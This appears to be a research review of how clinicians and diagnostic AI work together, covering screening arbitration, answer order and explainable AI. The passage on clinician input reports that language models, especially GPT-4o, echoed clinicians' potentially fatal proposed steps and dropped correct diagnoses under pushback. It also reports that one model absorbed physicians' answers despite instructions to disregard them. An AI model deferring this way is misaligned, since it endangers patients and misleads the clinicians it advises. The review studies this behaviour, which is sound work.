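*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the two studies, treats the overruled cancers as a reason to build trust and make the AI's results more explainable. Doing so could have helped with about half of those cancers.

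The best candidates are the 24 cancers that the AI had marked cleanly. A box shows where to look but not what the AI found there, so Warren and colleagues suggest adding the type of lesion and a confidence value. For the 20 women with extra boxes, a separate confidence value for each box might have directed the arbiters to the right one.

Explanations would have done little for the 36 women in whom the AI marked only the wrong areas. An accurate explanation would have exposed the mistake and made the arbiter more likely to dismiss the AI's advice. A persuasive one might have got the woman recalled, but the clinic would then have looked in the wrong place. Explanations also don't supply information the AI didn't have. An arbiter who cleared a woman because nothing had changed since her last mammogram needed a different model, one that could compare the new mammogram with the old one.

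If explanations had led the arbitrating radiologists to accept the AI's advice for all 48 women in whom it marked at least one cancer correctly, sensitivity in the AI arm would have risen from 49.2 to about 56 percent. This is an upper limit, because the experts who marked each cancer knew where it had later appeared, and a biopsy two or three years earlier might have found nothing.

Better explanations would also lead to more false alarms, because the AI's wrong flags would come with explanations too. If these had led the arbiters to reverse one in ten of their 2,307 correct dismissals, about 230 more healthy women would have been called back, raising total recalls by 13 percent. An explanation improves arbitration only if it makes right flags more convincing than wrong ones. The readers themselves pointed to training on when to trust the AI as another remedy, and the researchers add that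 feedback on which flagged women turned out to have cancer might help.

### Half the reading, more arbitration

The NHS has about 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needs, so time matters almost as much as accuracy. Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of screen reads but increased arbitrations by 53 percent:

| | Disagreements-only center | Every-recall center | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
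| Screen reads | 46,038 → 23,019 | 45,166 → 22,583 | 91,204 → 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 891 → 2,158 | 2,558 → 3,125 | 3,449 → 5,283 |
| Time saved, as published | 36% | 44% | 40% |
| Time saved, counting arbitration in both arms | 33% | 34% | 34% |

The published time saving of 40 percent, which Xi and Golden repeat, is too high. It is based on the assumption that an arbitration takes as long as five screen reads. At that rate, the human arm needs the equivalent of 108,449 reads and the AI arm 72,017, a saving of 34 percent. Expressing the time saved as a share of the human arm's screen-reading time, without its arbitration time, gives exactly 40 percent. Kelly and colleagues included arbitration on both sides of the comparison and reached 32 percent, with 46 percent fewer screen reads and 60 percent more arbitrations.

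The 34 percent saving also leaves out the 8.7 percent of women in the original sample whose mammograms the AI could not process. They would still need two human readers. Adding them to both arms, with arbitration at the human arm's rate, reduces the saving to about 31 percent.

The estimate that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading comes from a 2005 British study, which timed them at 132 and 25 seconds. The estimate is old, but the time saving doesn't depend much on it. An arbitration would have to take as long as 25 single readings, or about ten minutes, before the AI arm stopped saving time. At the center that arbitrated only disagreements, where arbitrations more than doubled, the break-even point is 18 readings.

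Who arbitrates may be a bigger problem. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the AI would reduce the work of a larger group of staff and add to that of a smaller one. How much work it adds depends on the threshold score at which it flags a case, and a threshold that suits old images may not suit new ones. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently at two London services in the winter of 2023–24, it flagged 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women for recall, while the first human readers recommended recalling 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The researchers had chosen the threshold using images from about 2016. After they raised it, the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent, which at the second service was still about twice the human rate.

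### When the AI reads first

A hospital could also drop the separate arbiter and have a radiologist check the AI's reading directly. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or Breast-SlimView, a commercial AI. Four other radiologists then read every case with the first reader's marks on screen, and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The study randomised both whether the marks came from the AI or a human and whether the second reader was told which.

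| First reader | Sensitivity and specificity alone | After the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% and 84.5% | 90.7% and 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% and 71.5% | 85.2% and 79.5% |

Second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they raised the sensitivity of its reading by less than two points, compared with six points for a colleague's reading. They dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers but none of a colleague's correct marks.

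When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the AI rather than a human. They interpret this as a sign that second readers scrutinized the AI more closely, but part of the difference may be that the AI's mistakes were easier to see. Second readers dismissed 63 percent of the AI's marks on large, benign calcifications but only 21 percent of its marks on benign masses. For half of the readings, they had not been told whether the marks came from an AI.

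The radiologists corrected an error in 19.1 percent of cases when they were told whether the first reader was a colleague or an AI, and in 13.6 percent when they were not. These figures combine AI and human first readers, so they don't establish that the label "AI" made people more alert. Disclosure also doesn't explain the dismissed cancers, since seven of the 13 dismissals happened with the source disclosed and six with it hidden. The rates would be different in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer and readers usually have older images for comparison.

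Sossavi and colleagues also describe ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which the AI's reading counted in real screening. Replacing one radiologist with AI left cancer detection about the same and increased arbitration by 38 percent. A later analysis of the trial found that radiologists in consensus discussions gave less weight to the AI's flags than to other radiologists' flags. The London arbiters' behavior was therefore probably not just a product of the study setting.

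### The arbiter's own threshold

The choice of arbiter can matter as much as the AI. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) combined independent judgments from three retina specialists and VUNO Med-FundusDx, a commercial AI, on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. They used the hybrid confirmation tree, whose rules amount to a majority vote. This took 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per image, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when two specialists read each image and a third broke ties.

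For diabetic eye disease and blocked retinal veins, the specialists mostly agreed with one another, and replacing one of them with the AI made no significant difference to accuracy. They agreed less on age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, which one specialist saw in 17.4 percent of images, another in 12.5 percent and the third in 7.8 percent. The three specialists together had a sensitivity of 84.5 percent for this disease. Combining the AI with the two specialists who saw it less often gave 84.2 percent, while the two combinations that included the specialist who saw it most often gave 91.6 and 95.0 percent. In those two combinations, specificity fell from almost 100 percent to about 98 percent.

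The AI's extra detections were kept only if one of the two humans would have called them disease without the AI's help. Something similar may have happened in London, where arbiters were asked to recall women for signs that earlier readers had looked at and passed over. A service that wants earlier detection from its AI may need arbiters with a lower threshold for recall, and would have to accept more false alarms. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the AI, because the same three specialists also helped set the reference diagnoses.

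### The EDITH trial

The British trial EDITH will test arbitration on women whose care depends on the outcome. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centers. Each clinic day is assigned at random to one of three arms:

- Two human readers, as now.
- One human reader, with the AI as the second.
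- AI triage, in which the AI sorts the mammograms first. One person reads those it rates as low risk and two people read those it rates as high risk, all of them knowing the rating. Cases with a very high score always go to arbitration.

Triage resembles the design of Sweden's MASAI trial, where an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists could choose to use an AI that labeled some mammograms as normal and prompted them to look again if they cleared one it had rated highly suspicious. In both studies the AI informed the radiologists reading the images, whereas in EDITH's second arm its assessment counts as a separate vote that arbiters can reject.

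In the EDITH trial, an AI arm counts as better only if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women screened, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. In the Warren study, the AI arm's lead fell from about 1.5 cancers per 1,000 before arbitration to 0.2 after it. If EDITH's arbiters treat the AI's flags as the London readers did, the second arm will probably miss the target, however good the AI is. Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist who worked on the London studies and is one of EDITH's lead researchers, said in an Imperial College London announcement by Dara O'Hare that the arbitration findings would help determine how the trial handles cases that the AI flags but a human reader considers clear.

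BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April 2025 as the start date for EDITH, but recruitment opened only in November 2026, beginning in Cambridgeshire, according to 张's Xinhua report, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). In early December, The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that nearly 700,000 women would be invited. Enrollment is due to run until November 2028, and counting interval cancers will take about three more years.

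## How can a clinician's own judgment be kept independent of the AI's?

The most direct way to keep a clinician's first judgment independent is to have her record an answer before she sees the AI's. In the trials so far, this order has not led to better final decisions than showing the AI's answer earlier, because clinicians seldom change their minds once they have committed to an answer. A hospital can also hide the AI's answer from the first reader altogether, which has done well in simulations. Another option is to have the AI supply evidence without a verdict, but there is little data on how this affects outcomes.

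### How strong the pull is

A common measure of anchoring on advice is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight a clinician gives to an AI's advice is how far she moves from her own estimate towards the AI's, where zero means she ignored the advice and one means she adopted it. If a pathologist thinks that 20 percent of the cells in a sample are tumor cells, the AI estimates 40 percent, and she settles on 30, the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people move about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average, and that general practitioners in one study gave an AI's cancer risk estimates a weight of about 0.54.

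Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less. In about 7 percent of the AI-assisted estimates, the expert had been on the correct side of 25 percent, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing, when working alone but followed the AI to the wrong side. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

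Giving the AI's estimate close to half the weight can be reasonable, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. It does harm when people give bad estimates as much weight as good ones, and this AI, a small cell-detection model, was highly accurate on only about half of the images. The 7 percent may also overstate the AI's effect, because experts vary a lot on this task and nobody repeated it without the AI to show how many answers would have changed anyway.

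### Four orders of work

| Order | What it protects | What it costs in time |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician sees the AI's answer, then the case | The AI's findings, which she can't overlook | Least, since she can go straight to what the AI found |
| She sees both at once | The AI's findings, with the evidence beside them | Little |
| She commits to an answer, then sees the AI's | A human opinion formed without the AI, and a record of it | A full unaided reading, plus a second look at every case |
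| She commits, and the AI's answer appears only if it differs | The same opinion and record, plus her attention for disputed cases | A full unaided reading, plus a second look at disputed cases |

AI-first viewing is hard to distinguish from simultaneous viewing in practice, because a radiologist shown both at once can look at the AI's box before the rest of the image. The Aberdeen screening service used a version of the disagreement-only order. With this order, clinicians soon learn that when the AI shows them nothing, it agrees with them, which could make them careless about cases that they and the AI both got wrong.

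When minutes count, clinicians may decide before they see a delayed AI recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested delayed recommendations in simulated emergencies, for decisions such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. In 134 of 408 decisions, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Several participants who did see a recommendation that contradicted them said it had made them reflect.

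### What happened when clinicians answered first

In *Who Goes First?*, an early clinical experiment on when to show AI advice, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 dog x-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight had to give their own answers before seeing it. The AI marked a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was 60 percent or more.

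Findings just above and just below that line should look much alike, so a jump in how often radiologists reported them is a sign that the triangle influenced the radiologists. Those who saw the AI's output at once reported 48 percent of the findings just above the line and 20 percent of those just below it. For those who answered before seeing it, the figures were 40 and 25 percent. Some of that smaller gap must reflect real differences between the images, because this group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers, about 5 percent of those that differed from the AI's.

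Anchoring made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On findings where radiologists normally agree, those who saw the AI's answer at once were right 96 percent of the time when the AI was correct, compared with 94 percent for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its answer at once were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for those who answered first. There was little sign of anchoring on findings that needed immediate care. Overall accuracy was 91 percent when the AI's answer was visible at once and 90 percent when the radiologist answered first, but only 7 percent of the possible findings were present, so marking none of them would have scored 93 percent.

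The experiment also offers some support for showing the AI's answer only when it differs from the clinician's. All but five of the 70 changes came in cases where the AI had disagreed, so hiding its agreements would have made very little difference.

A larger trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases in an hour, with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for joint diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. In both groups, the AI could also set out where it and the physician agreed and differed, and comment on each diagnosis.

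Physicians who saw the AI's advice before answering scored 85 percent, and those who answered first and then saw it scored 82, a difference that could easily be chance (95 percent interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The AI alone scored 87 percent on average. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The answer-first group had scored 75 percent before seeing the advice, so it seems to have helped them too, although some of their gain may have come from looking at the case again. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

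### Five protocols on four tasks

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compare a wider set of arrangements, or "protocols". Under "foreclosure" clinicians work without AI, and under "replacement" the AI works alone. Under the "traditional" protocol, clinicians see the AI's advice alongside the case. Under "inhibition" they must answer first and may then revise their answer.

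The "displacement" protocol is the same procedure as the hybrid confirmation tree. The AI never advises anyone, and if it disagrees with the first clinician, a second clinician decides the case without knowing about the disagreement.

| Protocol | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine x-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone (foreclosure) | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone (replacement) | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
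| AI alongside (traditional) | 84% | 82% | not run | not run |
| Clinician first (inhibition) | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinician judgments per case under displacement | 1.32 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.26 |

Displacement was the most accurate protocol on three of the four tasks, though its one-point lead on x-rays was not statistically significant. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it by drawing pairs of stored answers at random, so no clinician worked under it. For x-rays and endoscopy, they did not compare it with the traditional protocol, which came second on MRI.

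On ECGs, displacement did worse than the AI alone because the readers were right only 54 percent of the time, so a second reader added little. The traditional protocol's 82 percent is harder to explain. To reach that figure, if errors were independent, readers would have had to choose the right answer in about nine of every ten cases where either they or the AI, but not both, were right. Nobody in *Beyond AI advice* came near that on average. The readers who saw the AI alongside never worked without it, so their unaided accuracy is unknown, and they may have been better at reading ECGs than the other group.

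The paper also offers a chart for choosing a protocol based on the clinicians' accuracy, the AI's accuracy and how often clinicians rightly accept or reject its advice. The chart picked the best protocol for all four tasks, but the figures used to make those picks came from the same experiments. It is also unreliable for estimating how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing the second-best protocol. For x-rays, the formula behind the chart predicts 77 percent accuracy with the clinician-first protocol, but clinicians reached 88 percent.

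In all four direct comparisons of order (dog x-rays, written cases, knee MRI and ECG), clinicians who saw the AI's advice earlier did at least slightly better. The AI was also more accurate than the unaided clinicians in all four, so anchoring on its advice would tend to improve their answers. Answering first is more useful as protection against an AI that is less accurate than people think. It seems to provide that protection for trainee teachers, at least. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect in a randomized experiment, but also cautions that committing to a first answer may block useful corrections.

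Whether clinicians judge an image before or after seeing the AI's prediction, their errors and the AI's are not statistically independent, because both judgments are based on the same image. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own observations. A radiologist who does this counts the same evidence twice. When the AI also classifies a faint shadow she noticed as a tumor, she becomes more confident than she should, because the shadow may have misled both of them.

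### When the clinician steers the AI

An image classifier such as the one in Aberdeen never receives the radiologist's opinion, but a language model does if the clinician types her view into the prompt. In the Everett trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers in along with the case. Although the AI had instructions to disregard those answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3 percent of matched cases where the AI had gone first.

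*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 61 published hospital cases. The study tested eight models, all older than today's best, in 21 configurations, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model first analyzed the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and was told to do its own analysis.

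Expert input, which included the correct diagnosis, raised the share of AI lists containing that diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain surely came from the models copying the input. Misleading input, which left the correct diagnosis out, lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, but the drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

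The misleading input also contained harmful next steps of the kind an inexperienced doctor might suggest. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11 percent. A doctor may take the AI's repetition of her own bad idea as confirmation.

Models that were harder to mislead also tended to be harder to correct. GPT-4o always abandoned a wrong answer when Lopez and colleagues argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also abandoned a right answer 97 percent of the time when they argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning abandoned a right answer only 6 to 7 percent of the time, but it accepted a correction only 26 to 28 percent of the time.

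Two simple remedies helped. In the three models tested, adding a line in which the clinician admits to being unsure recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading input, without losing the benefit of expert input. Running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32 to 5 percent on average, but kept only 73 percent of the helpful steps.

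For models that easily change their answers to match the clinician's, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before the clinician enters her own. That analysis need not anchor her, because the software could lock in the AI's answer based on the case alone and show it only after she has committed to hers. The protection would be incomplete in a hospital, where referral letters and progress notes are full of other clinicians' opinions.

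### Evidence without a verdict

Another approach leaves the conclusion to the clinician. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) propose that the AI present two competing diagnoses, each with the best argument for it, and that the clinician judge between them. In the "Alternative" version, one system presents both diagnoses, and in the "Antagonist" version, two systems each argue for one.

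In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old man arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with chest pain that sharpens when he breathes in. He has a mild fever, a pulse of 115, low oxygen and a small shadow at the base of one lung. He had a knee replaced three weeks ago. An ordinary AI system might output "pneumonia" and list the fever and the shadow as reasons, and a busy doctor might agree and prescribe antibiotics.

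Under the Antagonist version, one system presents the case for pneumonia on those grounds. The other presents the case for a blood clot in the lung: the recent surgery makes a clot more likely, the oxygen level is too low for so small a shadow, and a clot that damages a patch of lung can cause both a shadow and a fever. The doctor now has to work out which facts distinguish the two diagnoses. The fever and the shadow fit both, so they do little to distinguish them. The surgery and the low oxygen favor a clot, so she orders a CT scan of the lung's arteries.

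The protocol has a drawback when the AI's first choice is right, because the doctor must then reject a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the AI's first choice is right in 80 percent of cases and one of its top two is right in 92 percent. To do as well as someone who always accepts the first choice, the doctor has to pick the right diagnosis in 87 percent of the cases where one of the two is right. In the 8 percent of all cases where both are wrong, a lively dispute between them could distract her from a third possibility.

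The paper doesn't show whether doctors can do this, because it describes a study still collecting data and reports no results. Each participant was to judge five cases with ordinary advice and then five under one of the judicial versions. Because the ordinary advice always came first, improvement from practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the new protocol.

With evaluative AI, the clinician names the diagnoses she is considering, and the system gives evidence for and against each. Fregosi and colleagues credit Miller with this shift from recommendations to hypotheses, but give no outcome figures for it. Everett's trial is the closest test among the trials described here. Its AI critiqued the physicians' diagnoses, but also offered its own. Because evaluative AI needs to see the clinician's hypotheses, a version that uses a language model is exposed to the steering that Lopez and colleagues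 measured. Diagnoses she never thought of may also go unexamined.

Reasoning cues are small pieces of information, such as an unusual feature of the case, a risk estimate or what other doctors did for similar patients. A cue is useful if it helps the clinician reason about the case, whether or not she accepts any recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed 25 physicians thinking aloud about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while using interfaces built from eight kinds of cue. Different cues led them to resolve contradictions, consider alternatives or settle on a plan. The study was not designed to test whether the cues improved their decisions.

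A randomized experiment by an overlapping team gives some reason for doubt. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases with one of three kinds of advice, and had experts rate the possible treatments:

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed it |
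|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three differed significantly from no AI, but showing a single recommendation did significantly better than showing the options to avoid, even though the recommended treatment was usually not optimal. Physicians followed the recommendation exactly about equally often whether it was good or bad, which looks like anchoring. But when it was bad, many chose a similar plan, with slightly more fluid or a different dose of a blood pressure drug, and those plans were often the best ones. A few wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

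So seeing the AI's verdict can prompt clinicians to think independently, and withholding it doesn't guarantee that they will. One physician said of the options, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." That complaint also applies to the judicial protocol, but this experiment didn't test that protocol because its options came without arguments for each.

In two-factor retrieval, the clinician sees the AI's diagnosis alongside four x-rays from other patients in whom physicians had confirmed that diagnosis, and compares them with her own patient's image. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. When the AI was right, the physicians were right 69 percent of the time with the extra images and 64 percent with the diagnosis alone,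 a gap well within the margin of error. When the AI was wrong, they were right 27 percent of the time either way. One limit of the method is that the extra images illustrate only the AI's diagnosis, so when it is wrong, they don't show the clinician what the correct one looks like.

### Is it worth making clinicians think first?

Designs that make people think before they take advice are called cognitive forcing. A designer can require the user to answer first, show the AI's advice only on request, or make the user wait for it. Fogliato and colleagues report that in earlier studies such methods improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but slowed decisions. Most experiments before theirs on whether to show advice before or after the user's own answer had used laypeople.

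The main objection to having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice is that they are short of time and dislike being slowed down. The delay seems modest. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image whether they answered first or saw the AI first. In the Everett trial, answering first took 688 seconds per case and seeing the AI first took 631, a difference that might be due to chance. Excluding the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or 15 percent. Neither trial reflects conditions in a screening clinic, where a reading takes less than half a minute and any extra step would take up a large share of that time.

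The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians dislike having to answer before they see the AI's advice. The radiologists who had to answer first rated the AI as less useful, but at least 95 percent of the physicians in each of Everett's groups said they would use the tool in daily work. Those physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, so they were probably more receptive to it than most physicians.

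Patients may prefer the slower order, in which the doctor judges the case before seeing the AI's advice. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 570 members of the German public to imagine visits to an eye doctor. Participants trusted decisions less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features of the image, but this difference did not appear when the doctor had judged the images first. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not clearly change.

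A harder objection is that people who commit to an answer first seldom change their minds, even when the advice is good. The veterinary radiologists kept their own answer in about 95 percent of their disagreements with the AI, although the AI was more accurate overall. Forcing people to think harder about their first answer doesn't solve this, and may make them more attached to it. Sending the disagreement to a colleague does solve it, but takes up that colleague's time. If no colleague is available, the choice depends on how well the hospital knows its AI. If the system has proved more accurate than the staff on the hospital's own patients, insisting on an answer first will probably mean fewer correct diagnoses. If the system is new or the scanner has changed, the unaided answer is worth the extra minute, because it is the only one that a fault in the AI cannot have influenced.

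## Do explanations of AI predictions improve clinicians' decisions?

Explanations of AI predictions have improved clinicians' decisions only slightly, if at all. Most of the benefit that researchers report for "explainable AI" comes from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. Many experiments compare people who have an explained AI with people who have no AI, which doesn't separate the two effects, because someone who does better with the explained AI may simply have copied a good answer. To measure the effect of the explanation, researchers need to compare people who see the AI's answer with an explanation to people who see the same answer without one.

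Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 papers to compare explained AI with no AI and with unexplained AI. People performed better with explained AI than with no AI by a Hedges' g of 0.52 (95 percent interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants), but better than with unexplained AI by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explained AI would outscore a random person with no AI about 64 percent of the time, and one with unexplained AI about 52.5 percent of the time.

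Even 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains from explanations. Haag graded each study for problems such as unclear assignment to groups or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis. The added gain from explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. In the comparison with no AI, low-risk studies reported the larger gain, which suggests that the benefit of the AI's answer is real.

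Hardly any of the participants were clinicians. Their tasks included judging whether mushrooms were edible, hotel reviews were fake or strawberries were rotten. Haag lists a medical sample for only one of the 27 papers, and its 81 neurology specialists made up about 1 percent of the 7,706 participants. In that paper, explanations did not consistently make decisions more accurate, and people who found the AI more explainable tended to do worse.

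Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because what they learn in one condition can carry over to the next. That design needs fewer participants, which helps when recruiting busy specialists, so the meta-analysis omits much of the medical evidence.

### How much comes from the answer and how much from the explanation

In four experiments, clinicians worked alone, then with an AI's answer, then with the answer and an explanation. One had 35 neurosurgeons each grade gliomas, a type of brain tumor, on 25 MRI scans. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*). Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimate a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its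 head (*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*). He, Ying and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians choose insulin doses for 40 cases and judged those doses against an expert panel's (*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*).

| Task and measure | Clinicians | Alone | With the AI's answer | With answer and explanation |
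|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading gliomas, accuracy | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma or mole, accuracy | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Age of a fetus, average error | 10 | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin dose, average error | 8 | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

The AI's answer accounted for about 85 percent of the total improvement in the first three experiments and about half in the insulin study. The gain from explanations was not statistically significant in the melanoma, ultrasound or insulin study. Among the neurosurgeons, the gain was one more correctly graded scan for every five surgeons.

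Practice might account for some of these gains. In the melanoma, ultrasound and insulin studies, clinicians saw the same cases at each stage, and the explained version always came last. A better design would have shown half of the clinicians the explained version before the unexplained one.

The explanation shown to the neurosurgeons was a heat map. The researchers had compared 16 ways of drawing one and picked the one that most faithfully showed what the model had used to make its prediction. The AI was 88.0 percent accurate, and when the surgeons saw only its answer, they were nearly as accurate. To do much better than the AI, they would have had to notice its mistakes, and even a faithful heat map did little to help them.

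Chanda and colleagues designed an AI that explained its diagnoses as a dermatologist would. It checked each lesion for a list of features, such as gray patterns or black dots near the edge, and classified the lesion as melanoma if it found at least two signs of it. It then named the features it had found and outlined them on the image. When clinicians saw these explanations rather than the AI's diagnoses alone, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12 percent and their trust in the AI by 18 percent, but their accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Fifty-two clinicians were more accurate with explanations, 34 were less accurate and 30 were equally accurate.

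Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 79.5 percent of cases instead of 77.1. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63 to 67.9 percent, although that increase could be due to chance. Clinicians did not trust the AI any less when it indicated that it was uncertain. Extra confidence without extra accuracy has a drawback in a hospital, because doctors who feel sure may not ask a colleague.

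In the ultrasound study, six of the ten clinicians made smaller errors with explanations and four made larger ones, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Comparing each clinician only with themselves gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, but the 95 percent interval, from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, is too wide to rule out either a useful benefit or a modest harm.

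The AI's estimates were off by only 9.4 days on average, so almost anything that made clinicians follow it more closely would have reduced their errors. One clinician agreed with 49 percent of its estimates before seeing explanations and 98 percent afterwards, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That clinician's agreement dropped from 97 to 69 percent, and their average error grew by 4.4 days. In both cases the explanations seem to have changed how much the clinician trusted the AI in general, rather than helping them judge which estimates to trust.

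The format of the explanations probably contributed to these mixed reactions. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus. The AI instead highlighted patches of the image that resembled patches from other fetuses of known age, and one participant complained that the highlighted areas were often unrelated to the image being assessed. None of the ten participants had used heat maps for image analysis before. Their willingness to use machine learning for this task in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale during the study.

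### When the advice or the explanation is wrong

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that used only correct advice. The researchers showed 223 North American physicians eight chest x-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. In half of the cases, arrows pointed to the abnormality. Some physicians read that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but a radiologist on the research team had prepared all of it, including the arrows.

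The arrows raised the accuracy of internists and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists, who had less room to improve, gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. With arrows and advice labeled "AI", the non-radiologists were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for radiologists who saw no arrows and were told the advice came from a colleague.

The advice was always right, so Gaube and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. A physician who used the arrow to check the diagnosis would therefore get the same score as one who just found the arrow convincing. They explain that they wanted to test an ideal scenario. They also report that physicians in their previous study, which used the same x-rays, often failed to dismiss wrong advice.

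Jabbour and colleagues included wrong advice in an experiment published later in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps explaining its predictions. The clinicians also saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The heat maps for these models often highlighted parts of the x-ray that were irrelevant to the disease, which should have been a warning. But the biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with heat maps, compared with 11.3 points without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

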